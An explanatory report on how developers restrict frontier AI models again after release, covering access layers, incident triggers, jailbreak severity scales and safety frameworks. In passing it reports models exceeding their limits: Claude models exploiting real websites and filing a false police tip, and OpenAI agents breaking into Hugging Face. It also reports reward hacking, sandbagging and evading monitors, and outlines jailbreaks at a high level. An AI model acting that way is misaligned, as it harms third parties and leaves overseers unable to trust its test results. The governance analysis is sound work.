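# How Access Restrictions on Frontier AI Systems Can Be Restored

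## What it means to confine an AI system again

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train them on large clusters of computers. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Most users never have them and instead rely on hosted access, which means they send requests to a model that runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider.

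A model's confinement is the set of limits on who may use it, what it will do for them, and what it can reach, such as websites or other computers. Developers spent years relaxing these limits, but in 2026 they restored some of them. In June, after an order from the US government, Anthropic switched off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. By October, OpenAI had cut off its frontier models from the live internet during training. A reimposed restriction is a limit that someone puts back after others already had the access.

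The word "frontier" has no fixed definition. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for pulling back models already in use, borrows a definition of frontier models as highly capable models that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety. That definition comes with a warning that binding regulation would need a much more precise one. Ranking models by capability is cruder, but it doesn't require settling how dangerous a model is before deciding whether it counts as frontier.

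Developers had relaxed the limits for ordinary commercial reasons. Turning customers away costs money. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) used Anthropic's share prospectus to calculate that the company earned $1.66–2.33 billion, or 5–7% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026 from customers it later classed as rule-breakers. Competition also discourages limits, since US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers also now sell agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, and an agent that cannot reach anything is of little use. Agents need access during training too. OpenAI called internet access useful for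 teaching models to browse even while withdrawing it, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. One of its security engineers, cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), described thousands of researchers building and changing training environments that draw on many different outside resources.

### Five layers

Confinement starts with the environment where a developer trains and tests a model. The model may run code or use a browser there, and the developer decides whether the machines can connect to anything outside it. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had exploited software flaws on real websites and, in one run, submitted a police tip form containing invented information. The restriction is to last until the company can establish that its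 safeguards and monitoring are reliable, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports.

A second layer is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, including before public release. Some of that work goes into building the next model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company calls the wait experimental. The wait is short, but it restricts a use of the model that customers never see.

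The third layer is who outside the company may use the model, and the developer can restrict a whole country or a single firm. From 12 November 2026 Anthropic closed Claude to organisations registered or headquartered in unsupported countries, including Russia, and to organisations under majority control from those countries, wherever their staff work. Anthropic describes this as a clarification of existing rules and not a new ban, according to CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все. Claude перекрывает доступ к ИИ для компаний* (2026). The effect on users may still have been large. The technical lead at one Russian developer told the news agency TASS that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had faced some obstacle, from an identity check to a full block. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* describes Anthropic withdrawing access from a single customer, its main competitor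 OpenAI.

The fourth layer covers the functions a model will perform. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add safeguards such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much this layer matters, because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. When Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier to block it. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

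The last question is who holds the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its name with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of models it judges too risky, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that even the most powerful models would be open. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*, DeepSeek says the policy does not move any model to closed release, so for now the company has only reserved the right to withhold weights.

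O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 toolkit contains user blocks, caps on how often people can query a model, limits on its features, bans on particular uses, and full shutdown. All of these apply to models that customers already use. Several of the 2026 restrictions applied to training, testing and the developer's own research.

### Why published weights cannot be called back

With hosted access, every request goes to a server, which checks the account, may run classifiers on the text, computes the model's answer and sends it back. Whoever runs the server can stop this process at any step, for one account or for everybody, without changing anything on the customer's side. That is why the June shutdown took only hours. The order came on 12 June, and Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that both models were off at 04:21 UTC on 13 June, shortly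 after midnight in Washington.

Developers can restrict access to a hosted model quickly, but businesses that have built products on it and come to depend on it may take longer to adjust. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to write the possibility of withdrawal into contracts and to agree in advance on fallback systems for critical users.

A developer cannot switch off copies of a model whose weights it has published, because they run on their holders' own hardware without sending anything back to the developer. Taking the files off its website stops only new downloads from that site; existing copies still work, and their holders can pass them on. The developer also cannot rely on its safeguards, because a filter on its server does not run on other people's machines, and a holder can retrain the model to remove the refusals it learned. Argumenty i Fakty reports that attackers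 have already done this with open models to write viruses and hacking programs. DeepSeek's policy accounts for this risk by requiring tests of each model without its built-in filters, to see how dangerous it would be if others ran it without them.

O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan because they consider its restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. A government could still punish people for hosting or using the files, but it would have to find them first. So a developer can tighten access restrictions only on models whose weights it has not yet released. Theft of the weights has much the same result as publication, because the developer can no longer cut off access. This is one reason Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links that work to the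 six-week delay of the company's next model.

### What a reimposed restriction is not

Three other practices look similar from outside, and news reports often use the word "pause" or "restrict" for all of them.

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more later. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers with the Trump administration's approval, according to The US News' *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. Nobody lost access, since the public had never had the model. But a staged release can turn into a reimposed restriction if the early users lose access, as Mythos 5's first partners did after three days.

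A development pause stops or delays the making of a new model and leaves existing ones in use. For example, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. A single announcement can include both a development pause and a reimposed restriction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a development pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. It also reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This was a reimposed restriction because researchers had already been running the models with those tools. OpenAI restored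 access one workload at a time.

Retirement replaces an old model with a newer one. It can look just like a shutdown to customers, because a model is no longer available. What customers get instead distinguishes retirement from a restriction, because retirement normally moves them to a more capable model, whereas a restriction leaves them with less. For example, when the new classifier blocks a request on Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic counts among its less capable models.

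### Four questions

To compare one mechanism with another, it helps to ask what triggers it, who acts, what they cut off, and what ends it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that answers all four. A company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send to its model. Agents built on the model become practical for the first time and spread widely. Then journalists reveal that opposition forces have used such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and a network of agents is found stealing trade secrets about computer chips. These discoveries trigger the company's security team to bring back the old hourly limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The company lifts the limit several months later, once it has identified the attackers and added more tracking.

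The same questions apply to a scheme that involves many firms, but the answer to who acts is quite different from that for a plan one company carries out alone. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a development pause that begins when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer halts certain research and development, other developers receive notice and halt related work, and each resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

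In practice, the fourth question gets the weakest answers. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on schedule, regardless of what anyone has learned in that time. Its limits on internet access in testing end when the company is satisfied with its own safeguards. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 when the government approved it. An exit condition that an outsider could check, such as a published test with a pass mark, is harder to find among these cases.

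### Three hard cases

A developer that finishes a model and does not release it is confining the model, which may be costly, but it is not reimposing a restriction, because customers can still do everything they could before. Anthropic did something close to this in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News adds that the company had continued to update its existing top models in recent months. If a developer's own staff had been using the unreleased model and then had to stop, that would count as a reimposed restriction at the layer of internal deployment.

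The same strict test excludes the 14-day wait and DeepSeek's new policy, because both tighten the rules for future models without taking anything away from current users. But for weights, a rule about the next model is the only kind of restriction that can work, so a definition that excluded such rules would leave out the most important decisions about weights. It seems better to keep the distinction between restricting current users and restricting future models, and to ask the four questions about both.

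A developer that tightens a filter without telling anyone has still confined the system again, because users can no longer get an answer they could get before. A refusal might come from a new filter, a fault, or the ordinary variation in a model's answers, and users cannot tell whether access has changed unless they tried the same request earlier. Anthropic announced its new classifier and said that Fable 5 users would receive a notice whenever the classifier blocked a request. When a company explains less, people guess. CNews reports that members of the online forum NodeSeek, trying to explain account closures in October, suspected that every Claude user had a hidden score, but nothing in the report confirms this.

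Finally, a developer can bar a model from the internet during training while continuing to sell it. OpenAI's customers can still use agents that browse live websites, but its frontier models now train on a stored copy of the web. This is a reimposed restriction because training runs used to have an internet connection, but it applies only to the training environment. It counts although it is only partial, since TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* notes that some monitoring and testing still requires outside connections. OpenAI says the rule will hold until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those safeguards would look like.

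## What can trigger a new restriction

Four main kinds of event or finding can trigger a new restriction on a frontier model. A developer may test a model and find that it has more of a dangerous capability than expected, such as skill at breaking into computers. Someone may show that a safeguard fails. A model, or a person using it, may cause harm or do something unauthorised. The tests may also stop producing useful results, so that the developer can no longer tell how dangerous the model is.

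The earliest warnings are usually the least certain. A test result is a prediction about what people could do with a model, whereas a break-in at another company has already happened. Lawmakers sometimes group the two together. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, US Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. These warnings reach different people at different times and fail in different ways.

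### Measured capability

Developers usually detect dangerous capabilities themselves by running evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The policies also commit developers to testing whether their models are approaching these thresholds.

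If this warning comes before release, the developer withholds access instead of withdrawing it. The warning leads to a reimposed restriction when it comes from retesting a model that customers or staff already use. Retesting makes sense because a model's practical abilities depend partly on what people build around it, like the agents in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested in 2025 that developers could also learn about capabilities by watching how earlier models behave in real use.

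Capability scores can be too low or too high. Testers will underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or instructions. A model can also get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured rates of reward hacking from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios, and a model might cheat more or less in a developer's tests. Still, the range is wide enough that somebody has to check how a model earned its score before using that score to justify a restriction.

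Thresholds also become outdated. In a report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum points out that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Attackers and defenders also need many of the same skills, so a model's high score at finding software flaws isn't enough to determine whether releasing it would do more harm than good.

### When tests stop giving answers

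METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, an estimate of how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In the May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

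A test can measure a model's ability only if it includes some tasks the model fails. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, testers can set a lower bound on its ability but cannot tell how far above that bound it is. For example, a developer that had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours could not use METR's tasks to tell a model at 20 hours from one at 60. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to work through them, while developers keep releasing new models.

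A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, or perform below its actual ability. Either would make it look safer than it is. Repeating the test doesn't help, since the model may detect it again. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its 2025 report that developers may increasingly have to consider capabilities that undermine the reliability of assessments. It saw some promise in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which could give testers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in the test.

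Developers and outside evaluators are best placed to notice that their tests have stopped working. They may notice well before anyone is harmed, but tests often stop working gradually. The failure is also easy to misread, since developers may take a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and critics may do the reverse.

One solution is to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. In 2025, Anthropic's policy, since rewritten, required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under such a rule, failure to measure a model's capabilities triggers the protections. But once models reach the maximum score on the tests, every new model triggers them, including harmless ones. This drawback seems easiest to justify when a mistake would be permanent, as with publishing weights.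 A developer that hosts the model has more room to release it and watch it closely.

### Safeguards that fail

Outsiders often find these failures. For example, the jailbreak report behind the June order against Fable 5 came from Amazon. Such a report can provide a warning before any criminal uses the technique, but it has to reach somebody who can act on it.

Jailbreaks can be hard to report to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests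 models for many developers, and the two report that even FAR.AI has had developers dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often against criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, and may also fear creating a record that someone could later use against them in court. Raw counts of jailbreaks could also mislead outsiders. A company with an open reporting channel will probably receive more reports than one that ignores them, so the more careful company could look worse. A better comparison would test every model under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) did this for four leading models and found that the cost of reliably breaking their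 safeguards differed more than a hundredfold.

A rule that restricted a model after any jailbreak would leave few models in use. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and it expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its own models. This is partly because its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer one of these requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only some specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. All three are safeguard failures, but they call for different responses.

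### Scoring a jailbreak

After the June order, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It uses four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
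- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Assessors add up the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, whatever its other features.

In a hypothetical minor case, a prompt circulating online gets a model to point out a simple flaw in a short program. The prompt works on the first attempt, but free tools can find the same flaw. In a hypothetical severe case, another public prompt gets the model to produce expert-level attacks on many kinds of software. No other available tool can match these attacks, and even a novice can use the prompt.

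| Criterion | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so scoring stops | Highest score |
| Breadth | Not scored | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Highest score |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest score |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Now suppose that only one trusted researcher knows the severe technique and keeps it confidential. Its discoverability falls to zero and the total falls with it, although the model would still do the same things for anyone who had the prompt. This makes sense if the score is meant to set how fast a developer must respond, but the lower score does not show that the model is safer.

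The score also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell at that time would rate as severe, assuming nothing else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A jailbreak of one developer's model can therefore become less severe when a competitor releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, because the jailbreak then adds less danger, even though the total danger has not gone down.

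Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon. This protects against a formula that misses something important, but it also causes more false alarms.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of four criteria. It also scores how widely a technique applies, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth criterion is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, even though an agent that stays jailbroken for hours could do much more than a chatbot that gives one bad answer.

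The industry's framework was still unfinished in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its four criteria, each scored from zero to three, are very similar to those in Anthropic's draft. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the system in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Tom's Hardware noticed the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary security practices should deal with it.

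Even a finished scale would not specify what to do at each level. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not commit to withdrawing the model.

### False alarms

Probably only a small share of reported jailbreaks are severe, so even a fairly accurate rule produces many mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 reported jailbreaks are severe, and a developer restricts its model whenever a test flags a report as severe. If the test catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 18 severe jailbreaks and 98 that are not severe.

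The developer then imposes 18 correct restrictions (90% of 20) and 98 false ones (10% of 980), and misses two severe cases. Only 18 of its 116 restrictions, about 16%, are needed. This happens even though the test isn't especially bad, because a tenth of the minor cases far outnumber all the severe ones.

If a correct restriction fully prevents the harm, whether the rule is still worth having depends on how much worse a missed severe case is than a false restriction. Compared with never restricting, the rule avoids 18 misses but adds 98 false restrictions, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.4 times (98 ÷ 18) as bad as a false restriction. Restricting after every report would avoid the last two misses but add 882 false restrictions, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 441 times as bad.

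| Severe cases per 1,000 | Correct restrictions | Missed cases | False restrictions | Rule beats never restricting if a miss costs more than | Always restricting beats the rule if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 5.4 false restrictions | 441 false restrictions |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1 false restriction | 81 false restrictions |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 0.4 false restrictions | 36 false restrictions |

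At 100 severe cases per 1,000, half of restrictions are correct. At 200, more than two thirds are. So a test that is a poor basis for restricting one model could be a good basis for restricting another that attracts more serious attacks or could do far more damage.

A second check would remove most of the false restrictions. If another team tests the 116 flagged reports with the same accuracy, and its errors are independent of the first team's, about 16 correct restrictions and 10 false ones remain. Roughly two more severe cases would be missed, and the check would take time. This is a good argument for the process that CNAS recommends, in which US government bodies would reproduce a reported attack and its variants and try it on models from across the industry before judging how severe it is. The second check would help less if both teams relied on the same misleading report, because they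 would make the same mistake.

The developer can also reduce the harm from false alarms. CNAS lists responses that range from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to people with a verified identity, to cutting off the public. Since a mistaken shutdown affects every customer while a mistaken patch may block some harmless requests, it makes sense to patch on weak evidence but require stronger evidence for a shutdown, unless missing a real threat would be catastrophic and there is no time to check.

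Nobody outside the companies knows what proportion of reports are severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. With those figures, a regulator could work out a proposed rule's false-alarm rate before adopting it.

### Harm and unauthorised action

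Harm is the strongest evidence that something is wrong, but it is also the last to appear. A victim, the police or a developer reading its own logs may be the first to notice it. An unauthorised action can serve as a warning even when it does little damage, and one such action led Anthropic to restrict internet access in its internal tests.

Investigators may struggle to tell whether the model, its user or a badly configured test caused one of these events, and each cause calls for a different restriction. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because people who misuse a model successfully have reason to hide it. A single dramatic event can also draw attention away from a more common problem.

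Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum differ on how much weight to give consequences. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft holds that people should judge an incident by its results, such as unauthorised access to a system, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The Frontier Model Forum's scale instead rates what a technique would make possible. Microsoft's approach suits a company deciding how to respond to a breach, but a developer deciding whether to restrict a model before a breach can only consider potential harm.

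### What state laws require developers to report

Since developers may prefer not to create a record of their failures, some US states now require one. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four things as incidents:

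- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last of these excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. It is also the only one that doesn't require harm. Under this definition, a jailbreak alone is not an incident, and neither is theft of the weights if nobody gets hurt. An agent's break-in at another company often wouldn't count either. The law therefore mainly produces triggers of the late kind, and its ordinary deadline is slow by the standards of 2026, when the government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release.

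New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 relies on audits as well as incident reports. An audit can reveal a missing or broken safeguard before anyone gets hurt, which an incident report under California's definition rarely does. But audits at fixed intervals may miss a problem that appears the week after a visit.

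Neither California's law nor New York's gives officials the power to withdraw a model. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to report an incident. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped it. In both states, an incident report can give someone a reason to restrict a model, but the authority to do so has to come from elsewhere.

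Two federal proposals would authorize the suspension or shutdown of AI systems under different conditions. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting and independent audits with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore act on a prediction, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would allow shutdown orders when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents.

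## Developers' safety frameworks and their capability thresholds

In their published safety policies, often called safety frameworks, developers promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, they will put specified safeguards in place before taking a given step. For example, OpenAI promises to have strong protections against misuse before it releases a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon.

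A developer that promises to build safeguards before taking a step, such as releasing a model, can still keep the promise if it can't build them, by not taking the step. But what the promise covers depends on which step it names. Suppose a company finds that a model is below the capability threshold and releases it, and three months later new tools make the model dangerous. A promise about what must happen before release doesn't cover this case. To restrict the model again, the company would need a separate rule for released models or would have to act voluntarily.

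### Thresholds and the steps they govern

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, which in simplified form are:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
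| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

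At the High threshold, OpenAI must secure the model during development. For biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. If the model has High cyber capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself when deploying it internally at large scale. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. In 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had.

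*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also said the framework was unclear about how much assurance OpenAI would need before accepting its own safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
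- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI systems have enough access to sensitive assets, and enough ability to act secretly, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely.
- Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress.

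There is no threshold for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as a doubling of the rate of progress, which is more demanding than it sounds because progress compounds. If developers normally triple both computing power and training efficiency each year, the combined annual gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. The July version also specifies that the speed-up must show in the total pace of progress. If AI did much of the research but other factors slowed progress by the same amount, the threshold would not be crossed under this test.

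The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. To guard against new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

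Anthropic's main regular duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's publicly available models and some internal ones, and explains whether Anthropic thinks their benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

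Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A September 2025 update narrowed the CCL definitions to the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). Before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant CCL, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. The update extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

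### Who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse the final decision.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only afterwards. The board and the Trust must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors creating similar risks. Outside review is required if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the published version omits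 important information. Outside reviewers can criticise a decision publicly but cannot block it.

Google DeepMind also decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. All three companies can therefore restrict a model quickly without asking anyone, but they can also decide on their own that a restriction is unnecessary.

### What the frameworks require after release

If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", its framework requires it to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The review could lead to a restriction or to no change. The framework does not require OpenAI to withdraw a released model.

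Some changes to a released model trigger a new assessment. For example, under its framework, OpenAI must reassess a model before letting customers retrain it if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. The framework is less clear about what happens when outsiders find better ways to use a model that OpenAI has not changed. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities and commits to reassessing the tests "as needed", but sets no deadline.

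Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to withdraw a model and substitute a less capable one if the model crossed a threshold and the company could not put either the required safeguards or adequate temporary ones in place. The 2026 policy has no equivalent requirement. Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards it has described in a Risk Report, or else report the change, generally in a later Risk Report. Where no specific commitment applies, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

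A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers more of what happens after release. Published in May 2026 to explain OpenAI's compliance with Californian and European law, it includes procedures for detecting, investigating, mitigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

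*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for hosted models, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large-scale, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This seems a reasonable argument for leaving withdrawal to the developer's judgement when misuse grows gradually. The argument is weaker if the first attack is already severe, and it assumes that the developer will act on the warning.

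### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced for the first time that one of its models might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the judgement of experts.

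The framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical threshold, even without proof that they have reached it. OpenAI paused some training, including work on Astra and its successors, while it improved its isolation and monitoring of models. Besides the threshold, OpenAI cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the pause, so it's hard to know how much training it would have paused because of the test results alone.

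By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, the model could break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, without step-by-step human guidance. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the added safeguards included stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

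Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model. The rollout started with selected organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to the strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

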